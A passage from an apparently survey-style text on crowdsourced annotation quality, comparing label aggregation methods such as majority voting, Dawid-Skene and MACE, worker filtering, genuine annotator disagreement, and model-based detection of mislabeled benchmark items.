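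The eight-item example also shows how the method can fail. If the right answer to item 8 were yes, and A and B had misread it in the same way, the votes would be the same as before. The algorithm would still replace the correct majority label with a wrong one, with more than 99% confidence.

Researchers disagree about how much such shared mistakes matter. In *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, Simpson and Gurevych (2018) accept the assumption of independence on the grounds that dependence between workers doesn't usually change which label is most probable. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) studied language models that grade answers. They constructed a case with three graders in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though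 it uses each grader's exact accuracy. They also proved that, for some groups of graders who are each better than chance, such a method keeps making errors however many graders there are. The independence assumption is probably more suitable for people reading sentences on their own than for workers pasting answers from the same chatbot.

Confusion tables help a lot when workers make mistakes independently but make one kind more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve workers who missed true matches more often than they accepted false ones. Two of the workers were worse than chance. With three votes per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. Weighting each worker by a single reliability score did no better than majority voting, because one score doesn't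 distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. When the simulation left out the two bad workers and made mistakes equally likely on both kinds of item, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

### MACE

A confusion table takes many votes to fill in when there are many labels. With nine labels it has 81 cells, and a worker who labels only 30 items leaves most of them empty. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) proposed a smaller model called Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation.

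MACE describes each worker with a competence, θ, and a spamming strategy, ξ. Competence is the probability that the worker does the task on a given item, and the strategy is a list of probabilities, one per label, that applies when the worker doesn't. A worker who does the task always gives the right label. A worker who is spamming picks a label from the strategy without regard to the item. The chance that a worker gives label a is therefore

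θ + (1 − θ) × ξ(a) if a is the true label

(1 − θ) × ξ(a) if it is not

A worker with a competence of 0.7 and a strategy of always saying yes is right on every item whose answer is yes and on 70% of those whose answer is no. Workers D and E above would have a competence of 0. The software alternates between estimating these numbers and estimating the labels, much as Dawid-Skene does. It runs this from 100 random starting guesses and keeps the result that best explains the votes.

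Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of the tasks for which Snow and colleagues had both crowd and expert labels. MACE matched the expert label on 93% of the sentence inference items, compared with 90% for majority voting. The figures were 94% and 93% on event ordering, and both methods got 99% on the senses of "president". On sentence inference, MACE matched the expert label on about 24 more of the 800 items than majority voting did.

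MACE identified good workers better than average kappa did. The competence scores from one version of MACE had a correlation of at least 0.90 with workers' true accuracy on all three tasks, while each worker's average kappa with the others had correlations of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The 0.13 is for the "president" task, where nearly everyone chose the same few labels, which lowers kappa.

MACE makes the simplifying assumption that a worker's mistakes don't depend on the true label, so a conscientious worker who regularly mistakes neutral pairs for entailment doesn't fit the model. Simpson and Gurevych compared several methods on tasks in which workers mark phrases in a text. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that workers marked.

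| Method | Names in news | Patients in medical abstracts | Arguments in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 67.3 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Majority vote | 65.4 | 64.3 | 34.8 |
| MACE | 70.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Dawid-Skene | 74.4 | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| Simpson and Gurevych's model | 77.4 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

MACE beat majority voting on names but did far worse on the medical abstracts, where only about a quarter of the phrases it marked were correct. Most words in an abstract fall outside the phrases to be marked, and workers often miss phrases, so MACE may have treated too many of their "nothing here" votes as spam. Simpson and Gurevych's model did best on all three tasks, partly because it uses the previous word's label. It only just matched the best single worker on arguments, in a test of only 100 sentences, but researchers can't identify the best worker without an answer key.

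### Removing workers

Dawid-Skene and MACE keep every worker but give some less weight. Many benchmark builders remove workers instead. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz et al., 2019) describes how a team at IBM did this for 6,257 short arguments on topics such as vaccination and online shopping. Debate club members and visitors to live demonstrations wrote the arguments, and crowdworkers judged them.

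Between 15 and 17 workers judged each argument. They first said whether it was for or against the topic, which shows whether they had read it. They then said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. An argument's quality score is the share of workers who said yes. At least a fifth of each worker's judgments were on hidden test questions with known answers. These covered only the for-or-against part, since quality is partly a matter of taste.

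The researchers discarded all the judgments of any worker who

- failed at least 20% of the test questions,
- had an average kappa of 0.35 or less with other workers on the for-or-against question, or
- answered yes to at least 80% of the quality questions.

They then dropped every argument with fewer than seven judgments left. About 5,300 arguments survived, or 85%, with an average of 11.4 judgments each.

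How well a test-question rule works depends on how many test questions each worker answers. A careful worker who gets 90% of them right has a 26% chance of missing at least two out of ten, which is enough for removal. With 50 test questions, the chance of missing at least a fifth falls to about 2%. A worker guessing at random on ten for-or-against questions would miss at least two 99% of the time, so a short test catches guessers but also removes many careful workers. The rule can't catch a worker who reads the argument and identifies its side correctly but rates its quality at random.

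Workers who had judged few arguments could not fail the kappa rule. The researchers calculated kappa between two workers only if both had judged at least 50 of the same arguments, and averaged a worker's kappas only if there were at least five. Workers below these limits supplied only 1% to 3% of the judgments.

The 80% rule is meant to catch workers who give the same answer regardless of the item, but they can easily stay under such a cutoff. Of the nine workers Yang and colleagues excluded from SessionIntentBench, none gave the same answer more than 78% of the time. The cutoff can also remove honest workers who judge generously or happened to see good arguments. A worker who likes 65% of all arguments has about a 12% chance of saying yes to at least 16 of the first 20.

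After filtering, the average kappa was 0.69 on the for-or-against question but only 0.1 on quality. Toledo and colleagues argue that the quality scores are still meaningful. When other workers compared pairs of arguments directly, they preferred the higher-scoring one in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. Workers also compared every pair in 892 sets of three arguments, and 96.2% of these sets could be ranked without contradiction, compared with 75% expected from random choices.

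This is good evidence that the averages carry information, though individual scores are still rough. With seven yes-or-no judgments, an argument's score has a standard error of up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For arguments with at least 14 judgments, the researchers split the judges into two groups, whose scores correlated at 0.53.

The IBM team also used MACE to drop the least certain arguments. Kappa on the remaining arguments was 0.08 or 0.09, depending on how many they dropped, compared with 0.1 under their own rules, which they kept. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is a weak reason to choose one method over another, and kappa is a poor way to compare filters in general. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the workers who agree least always raises agreement, whether or not those workers were wrong. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation*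 that such filters often remove honest workers with minority opinions.

Recent annotation studies use many of the same checks. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers put three posts that stated which label to choose into every batch of 30, and discarded the batch if a worker failed two of them. They also blocked known AI browser agents and deleted answers from workers who had copied the text of a post. Such checks sometimes remove very few people, as in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where only four of 424 Prolific workers failed the attention checks. These workers came from a pool experienced in evaluating AI, so they may have been unusually careful, or the checks may have been too easy to catch careless workers.

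Removing the most obvious cases of workers who give fixed answers may make little difference to the results either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) dropped everyone who had given the same answer to all 20 texts. One of its main results, the slope linking disagreement among workers to disagreement among language models, rose from 0.339 to 0.343.

### Dropping uncertain items

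Builders can also keep all the workers and drop the items on which the workers disagree. Suppose again that five independent workers are each right 80% of the time, and that the builder keeps only items on which at least four agree. This drops 26% of the items and raises label accuracy from 94.2% to 99.1%.

The gain is smaller when workers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the items contain a trap, the same rule drops 13% of the items and raises accuracy from 83% to 88%.

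MACE allows a finer cutoff than a vote count because it gives a probability for each item's label. Hovy and colleagues used it to drop the 10% of items with the least certain labels, which raised accuracy from 93% to 95% on sentence inference and from 94% to 97% on event ordering. One version of MACE reached 98% on both tasks after dropping a quarter of the items.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared the probabilities that aggregation methods give for their labels being correct with actual accuracy on 39 sets of crowd labels. The share of votes for the winning label generally underestimated the chance that it was right, while the probabilities from Dawid-Skene were generally too high.

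Vote shares underestimate how likely a label is to be right. If five independent workers are each right 80% of the time, a label that wins by three votes to two has a 60% vote share but is right 80% of the time, and a label that wins by four to one has an 80% share but is right 98% of the time. Shared mistakes among workers would explain why Dawid-Skene is overconfident, because the algorithm counts each repeated mistake as new evidence. On the sentence inference labels from Snow and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.9 percentage points for vote shares and 6.8 for Dawid-Skene. A 90% confidence cutoff therefore means different things under the two methods, and a benchmark builder needs some items with known answers to measure how accurate the kept labels are.

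### Checking workers against themselves

When there is no right answer, as with questions of preference, researchers can check whether a worker's answers are consistent with each other. In the method from *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), workers estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that system X is better than system Y. As an optional check, they also estimate the chance that Y is better than X. The two answers should add up to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded workers whose answers added up to more than 110, which left some room for imprecision.

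They used the check in an experiment on images from OpenAI's DALL-E. One system passed prompts to DALL-E unchanged, and the other scrambled the words first. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers, all with approval rates above 98% and at least 100 completed tasks, compared the two systems four times, with a different number of images each time, and gave both estimates for each comparison. Only 29 workers remained after the removal of those who gave incoherent answers, weren't native English speakers, or took part more than once. In an earlier experiment on stories by the same researchers, which didn't use the coherence check, the last two criteria removed 10 of 100 workers.

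Workers preferred the unscrambled prompts before filtering and preferred them more strongly afterwards. The two ways of asking the question also gave more consistent results. Before filtering, workers were more willing to say that one system was better than to say that the other was worse.

The check catches most workers who type random numbers. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 add up to more than 110 about 40% of the time, so a random typist would pass all four comparisons only about 13% of the time. But a worker who answers 50 to everything always passes, as does one who puts 20 in both boxes, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky set no lower limit. Workers can therefore pass the check without looking at the images.

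### How much error remains

Researchers need the original votes and a trustworthy answer key to measure the errors that remain after filtering. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) had both for *NoiseBench*, a benchmark of the effects of label errors in training data. The task is to find names in news articles and classify them as people, places, organizations or other things. *NoiseBench* compares crowd labels for 5,885 sentences, taken from an earlier study with 47 workers, with a carefully corrected version of the same data. It measures noise as 100 minus the F1 score, which is not the same as the share of wrong labels.

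Majority voting left 36.6% noise. The corrected data contain 9,685 names, and the majority labels mark 7,188, of which 5,352 are exactly right. About 62% of the errors are names that the majority missed altogether. Majority voting is weak when something is easy to overlook, because if only two of five workers notice a name, the other three outvote them.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then calculated the least noise that any method of combining the votes could leave. They used the correct label wherever at least one worker had given it, and the majority label elsewhere. This left 15.3% noise, compared with 5.5% for the original expert labels. No real method could do this, because it requires the answer key.

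Simpson and Gurevych's results on names in news come from the same crowd labels, but with different sentences and an older answer key. Their F1 scores were 65.4 for majority voting and 77.4 for their own model, or about 35% and 23% noise. If the two studies are roughly comparable, their model closed a little over half of the gap between majority voting and the best possible combination of the workers' labels. Reweighting the workers can't remove the last 15.3% of noise, because it comes from names that no worker labelled correctly, and those need new labels.

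## Telling errors apart from genuine disagreement

Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE all assume that each item has one right answer. But careful readers may disagree for good reasons about whether a comment is offensive or whether one sentence follows from another. In such cases, a filter that rewards agreement will remove reasonable answers along with the errors.

### Disagreement that more votes don't remove

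If people disagreed only because some were careless, a large number of ratings would cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* with 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five inference datasets. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers rated each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings, leaving 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

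"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" fitted two statistical models to the ratings for each sentence pair, after setting ten ratings aside. One model was a single bell curve, the pattern expected if everyone were aiming at the same answer and sometimes missing. The other could use several curves. It rarely predicted the ten unseen ratings worse than the single curve did, as it would have if the extra curves had only been fitting noise. In about 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. One such pair depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the assumption of one answer fits most of the data.

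Missing context could explain the split ratings, since readers may imagine different situations. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had workers compare single words, whole sentences, or a sentence with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, so some of the increase may come from carelessness. But ratings were also more likely to form separate clusters for sentences and paragraphs than for single words, and random carelessness wouldn't cause that.

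Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original votes matched the gold label. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers a third benchmark, on everyday explanations.

To exclude careless workers without excluding people who disagreed, one study tested workers only on easy items, where more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had given the same answer. Newcomers had to get five of these right to start. Easy items then made up about a tenth of their work, and anyone who fell below 75% on them lost access. For the SNLI and MNLI pairs, about 40% of workers failed the entry test. Among those who stayed, average accuracy on the easy items levelled off at about 92%.

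Two of the SNLI pairs show what the extra votes can reveal:

| Caption | Sentence to judge | Five original votes | 100 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

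Both pairs received the same original votes. The headphones pair has a label error, and its seven votes for entailment are about what an 8% rate of annotator mistakes would produce. In the parachute pair, both answers are defensible.

The headphones error could easily have happened by chance. The writer's own label was one of the five votes, so a writer aiming for entailment needed only two of the four checkers to agree for a majority. If 7% of readers would choose entailment, at least two of four checkers will choose it about 3% of the time. The development set has 10,000 pairs, so an outcome this rare for any one pair could still occur in some of them.

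The new majority differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. Some of these changes correct errors, and others are close splits that fell the other way. To see how stable the results were, Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels from a separate group of workers for 200 pairs in each set. The two groups' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, so the majority answer sometimes depended on which 100 people voted. The proportions of votes were much more stable. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the two groups' proportions were 0.06 to 0.07 apart on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 between the workers' votes and an even three-way split.

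### What filters remove when opinions differ

To find out whether a filter removes spammers or dissenters, researchers need data that still include the answers of known spammers. Such data are scarce. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. For most of the others, either nobody had recorded who the spammers were or their answers were no longer available.

In DICES-350, one of the two datasets, 123 people each rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 of them were known spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers each answered the same 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork on a seven-point scale, and 40 were known spammers.

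Fleisig and colleagues scored each annotator by MACE competence, by average kappa with the others, and by CrowdTruth. They removed progressively more of the lowest scorers and compared the results with removing annotators at random. CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other annotators by their agreement with the combined answer on each item. It gives less weight to items that divide annotators, so dissent on an ambiguous item lowers an annotator's score less than dissent on a clear one.

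Accuracy here is the share of people a filter classified correctly. Removing nobody scores 85% on the harmful-language data and 81% on the survey, because most people are honest. Removing a spammer raises the score by as much as removing an honest person lowers it, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. No filter did this on the survey at any cutoff. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa did so when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at 2% to 4%, which is two to five people in a group that included 19 spammers.

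Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average answer on each item after filtering with the average among non-spammers. On the survey, the average changed little until about 5% of people had been removed, then drifted away from the non-spammers' average. On the harmful-language data, CrowdTruth caused this drift much faster than the other methods. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers to each item, and CrowdTruth reduced it most.

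To learn why the filters missed so many spammers, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real ones with simulated ones. Some answered at random, and others always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

| Spammers | Data | MACE | CrowdTruth | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Harmful language | Beats doing nothing if it removes under 10% | Soon worse than doing nothing | Beats doing nothing if it removes under 10% |
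| Real | Survey | Never beats doing nothing | Never beats doing nothing | Never beats doing nothing |
| Simulated, random answers | Both | Beats doing nothing | Beats doing nothing | Beats doing nothing |
| Simulated, fixed answer | Harmful language | Finds every spammer | Never beats doing nothing | Never beats doing nothing |
| Simulated, fixed answer | Survey | Never beats doing nothing | Never beats doing nothing | Never beats doing nothing |

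On questions of opinion, someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with other people more often than an honest worker does. Suppose 60% of people would answer no to each question and 40% yes. A spammer who always says no matches a randomly chosen honest worker 60% of the time, while two honest workers match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). MACE failed on the survey for a similar reason. The same answer was the most common one on most questions, so a worker who always chose it appeared to be right nearly every time.

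Real spammers were closer to the kind who give fixed answers. Most gave answers that resembled those of honest workers, and the few who stood out gave unusually uniform answers, like the nine people Yang and colleagues excluded from SessionIntentBench. Honest workers' answers therefore tended to be more varied than those of the spammers a filter could detect.

Fleisig and colleagues list several limits of their study. The datasets' creators identified spammers using attention checks, manual review and other signals, so they may have misjudged some people. The filters used only the annotators' answers, and Fleisig and colleagues expect that adding response times or test questions would help. Both datasets ask for opinions, so the results don't show that these filters fail on questions with right answers. MACE did well on such questions in tests by Hovy and colleagues.

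### Asking annotators for their reasons

Vote counts show how rare an answer is, but annotators may have a good reason for a rare answer. For VariErr NLI, Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore had four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, label 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and justify each label in a sentence. Annotators could choose as many labels as they thought applied. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 explanations without names attached, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

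In one pair, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction, explaining that the text says five or six cents and not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, so contradiction counts as an error here. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so the label would have counted as valid if their judgments had been used instead.

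Of the 878 labels the annotators gave the 500 pairs, 129 were errors, or about 15%. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and each pair still had 1.5 labels on average. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the other annotators' judgments to identify errors instead, alpha reached 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28 labels. Some disagreement therefore remained even after strict checking by attentive readers, though these pairs came from a set chosen for disagreement. The work took about 41 hours per annotator, or 20 minutes per pair across all annotators.

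Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error and counted the actual errors among the top 100.

| Ranking method | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other three annotators | 47 |

Of the 100 labels that crowd votes ranked as most suspicious, 65 had an annotator who still stood by their reasoning. This is evidence against treating rare answers as mistakes.

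VariErr's definition of an error has weaknesses. An annotator who misreads a sentence the same way twice will approve their own mistake, and people differ in how strictly they judge themselves. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), Chew, Eckman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same data. It estimated that a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own labels, one who was a standard deviation stricter about 21%, and one who was a standard deviation more lenient about 2%. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

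Chew and colleagues also used the data to test whether each inference item has one right answer. If some items confuse everyone, the chance that a judge accepts an explanation should depend mostly on the item, and it makes sense to assume one right answer. If some people consistently accept each other's reasoning, that chance should depend on who is judging whom, which would suggest stable differences in interpretation. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairings of writer and judge, and 0.13 for writers.

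Chew and colleagues conclude that stable individual differences describe these data better than a single truth does, but the numbers only partly support this. The largest component, the difference between judges, may just reflect strictness. Items matter about twice as much as pairings, and in four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own explanations. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree consistently because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

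In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to reduce the labor by using language models for both steps. Four open-weight models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, wrote explanations for each possible label and then scored each explanation from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold. The models justified nearly all three labels on every pair, while the human annotators had justified 1.76 on average, so separating good labels from bad ones depended almost entirely on the scores. When Zuo and colleagues used the scores to rank the human labels, the top 100 contained 31 errors in the best setup and between 12 and 26 in the others.

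EVADE did better in a training experiment. Zuo and colleagues trained two small language models on VariErr's labels and tested how well they predicted the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 workers on other pairs. They scored the predictions by F1, where higher is better, and by KL divergence, the gap between the predicted and actual proportions of votes, where lower is better.

| Training labels | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | KL, BERT | KL, RoBERTa |
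|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human labels | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Without errors found by the annotators | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Without errors found by EVADE (12 setups) | 0.59–0.64 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.170–0.246 | 0.159–0.279 |

Compared with keeping all the labels, removing those that EVADE flagged as errors improved the F1 score in every setup but improved KL divergence in only one of 24 comparisons. Removing the labels that people had flagged as errors made both measures worse.

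This is weak evidence that the models find errors better than people do. The votes used for testing include careless ones, and training on cleaner labels may make a model worse at predicting those. A model can also get a better KL divergence by spreading its predictions across labels. BERT trained on an even three-way split for every pair, which contains no information about the pairs, had a KL divergence of 0.118, better than when it was trained on the human labels.

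### Whose answers disappear

Majority voting can remove the views of a whole group if its members tend to see an item differently. Adding votes helps remove independent mistakes, but it also removes more of the smaller group's view. Suppose a fifth of workers belong to a group in which 80% find a certain comment harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. A randomly chosen worker will call it harmful 32% of the time, a majority of five workers will do so 19% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so about 3% of the time.

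*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models that learn which features lead different groups to rate content as unsafe. For most demographic groups, the models learned rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labeled safe. These rules explained less of the disagreement for women, white people, Gen Z and people with college degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories and so closer to the majority. The models could learn only reasons to rate an item as more unsafe, so they can't show where a group was more tolerant than the majority.

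Removing workers can have a similar effect. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, warn that in sexism detection, discarding "unreliable" annotators and combining the remaining votes can silence valid minority opinions. Attention checks can also remove one group disproportionately if its members fail more often for reasons other than carelessness, such as reading in a second language. Fleisig and colleagues note that genuine workers sometimes fail these checks for innocent reasons.

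Clearer instructions and easier items also raise kappa, so *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, overstates the case when it argues that a high kappa requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels. But researchers do have an incentive to remove dissenters. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues note that reviewers may still ask for agreement scores and take low ones as a sign of poor data. They interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind, one of whom said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks.

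Differences between groups of annotators aren't always large. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Diaz, 2021) examined labels for positive and negative sentiment. Average agreement with the combined label was 0.42 for political moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and these differences were not statistically significant.

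Group membership is also a weak predictor of how one person will label a text. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict whether each of 5,002 people would call a comment toxic. Some of the models also used the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, others used the same categories with people assigned to them at random. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without gender, 62.3 with gender and 62.4 with random categories. The differences were not significant for any group.

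Groups can still differ on average. The models already had about 22 labels from each person, which may have provided most of the information that group membership could add. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that their data used a broad notion of toxicity, and they expect group membership to matter more for comments about the groups themselves. All their annotators were in the United States.

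Recruiting a demographically balanced set of workers doesn't guarantee a full range of opinions, and knowing a worker's demographic group doesn't show whether their unusual answer is a mistake. If the published data includes every individual answer, later researchers can examine how varied the opinions were and whether unusual answers were mistakes.

### When a test item needs one answer

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, recommend testing models only on items where the annotators agree, and using the rest to improve the theory behind the task. They divide items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin, so a model's score on a hard item is partly luck. A hard item can be added to the test later if the theory comes to provide a clear answer.

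Their model also estimates how many hard items annotators agree on by chance. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and disagree on 100. The model treats labels on hard items as coin flips, which match half the time, so about 100 more hard items are probably among the 900 agreements, or 11% of them. Kappa is 0.8, which researchers usually consider good. With five annotators, coin flips are unanimous only 6% of the time. If the five are unanimous on 660 of the 1,000 items, only about 23 of those are likely to be hard, even though kappa is about 0.64, which many researchers would consider too low.

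Later studies of disagreement challenge the coin-flip model. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found stable clusters of opinion, and in ChaosNLI two separate groups of 100 people gave similar proportions of votes. If 90% of people favor one answer to a hard item, five annotators will all choose it about 59% of the time. A set of unanimously labeled items can therefore contain many more with a real minority reading than the coin-flip model predicts.

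Arithmetic, factual questions and most reading comprehension are the most likely to have a single correct answer, so disagreement among annotators on these tasks points to a mistake or a flawed question. When annotators judge offensiveness, safety or the quality of an argument, their range of opinion is part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Dropping contested items from these benchmarks would leave only the easy cases and could skew the mix of topics.

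Natural language inference falls between these cases. A benchmark can fairly mark a model wrong for answering "entailment" on the headphones pair, where 93% of people chose neutral, but a single gold label on the parachute pair would mark half of human readers wrong. Benchmark builders can leave such pairs out of the accuracy score, or compare the model's probabilities with the proportions of human votes, as Nie and colleagues recommend.

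Measuring those proportions takes many votes. For an item that divides people evenly, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. Three to five votes per item, as in SNLI and SessionIntentBench, can often show that people disagree, but are too few to tell the parachute pair from the headphones pair.

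## Finding wrong labels with models

Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE all need the workers' individual votes, but many benchmarks come with only the final labels. Having people reread every item is expensive, and Truong and colleagues consider it too costly for a benchmark the size of MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects.

Researchers use models to decide which items people should reread first. They usually look for items where a model's answer conflicts with the gold label. The conflict can mean that the label is wrong, the model is wrong, or both answers are defensible, and methods differ mainly in how they try to tell these cases apart.

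### Trained classifiers

The older methods train an ordinary classifier on the benchmark's own labels and look for items that don't fit what it learned. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published the best known method, confident learning, in 2021, and Northcutt and others used it to audit ten popular test sets. *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) describes how confident learning works.

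A classifier can memorize a wrong label it trained on and then repeat it with confidence, so the researcher splits the data into several parts, say four, trains a classifier on three of them and has it predict the labels in the fourth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn gives every item a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.

Suppose the data consist of eight items with the labels yes and no:

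| Item | Published label | Predicted chance of yes | Predicted chance of no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | yes | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | no | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | no | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 8 | no | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each label gets its own threshold, which is the average chance the classifier gives that label on the items that carry it. For yes, this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70. For no, it is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.60. An item counts as confidently yes if its predicted chance of yes is at least 0.70, and as confidently no if its predicted chance of no is at least 0.60. The method then counts the items by published label and confident prediction:

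| | Confidently yes | Confidently no | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled yes | 3 | 1 (item 4) | 0 |
| Labeled no | 1 (item 8) | 2 | 1 (item 7) |

Items 4 and 8 are off the diagonal, where the label and the confident prediction differ, so the method flags them as likely errors. The classifier gives item 7 a 0.60 probability of yes, but this is below the threshold for yes, so the method doesn't flag it. Among items with a confident prediction, a quarter of those labeled yes and a third of those labeled no are off the diagonal. Applying these rates to all four items with each label gives an estimate of about 2.3 wrong labels out of eight.

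Separate thresholds help when a classifier is less confident in one label than the other. If it never assigned "no" a probability above 0.7, a fixed cutoff of 0.8 would miss every item wrongly labeled "yes". But mislabeled items also affect the thresholds. Without item 4, the threshold for "yes" would be 0.90, and the method would no longer flag item 8.

A simpler approach is to rank items by loss, as Chong, Hong and Manning did in 2022 with pretrained language models fine-tuned on the task. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the published label, so it is high when that probability is low. In the example, item 4 has a loss of 2.30, item 8 has 1.39, item 7 has 0.92 and the others are all below 0.25. The ranking has no built-in cutoff, so reviewers start at the top and stop when errors become too rare to be worth the time.

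Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, watches a single classifier as it learns. After each pass through the training data, the researcher records the chance the classifier gives each item's published label. The average over all passes is the item's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability. Here are three invented items over five passes:

| Item | Chance of the published label after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Region |
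|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.04 | Easy to learn |
| B | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |

Item C is the most likely to be mislabeled because the classifier consistently predicts a different label. Cartography needs only one classifier, while confident learning needs one for each part of the data. However, cartography's classifier trains on the same items it evaluates, so it may memorize some wrong labels and make those items look easy.

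All three methods learn from the labels they are checking, so they find isolated mistakes better than repeated ones. SQuAD 2.0 marks most questions containing "n't" as unanswerable. A classifier trained on it would probably learn that pattern and predict "unanswerable" for the Bahrain question, so ranking by loss would put the question near the bottom of the list.

Shevchenko and Bruches tested confident learning and cartography on three Russian text datasets. They removed the flagged items from the training data, retrained the classifier and measured its F1 score on an unmodified test set. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random.

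| Training data | Method | Items removed | Change in F1 from no filtering | Difference in F1 from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123 items) | Confident learning | 3.8% | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| | Cartography | 9.3% | −0.009 | +0.002 |
| Acceptability of sentences (8,524 items) | Confident learning | 18.4% | −0.037 | +0.017 |
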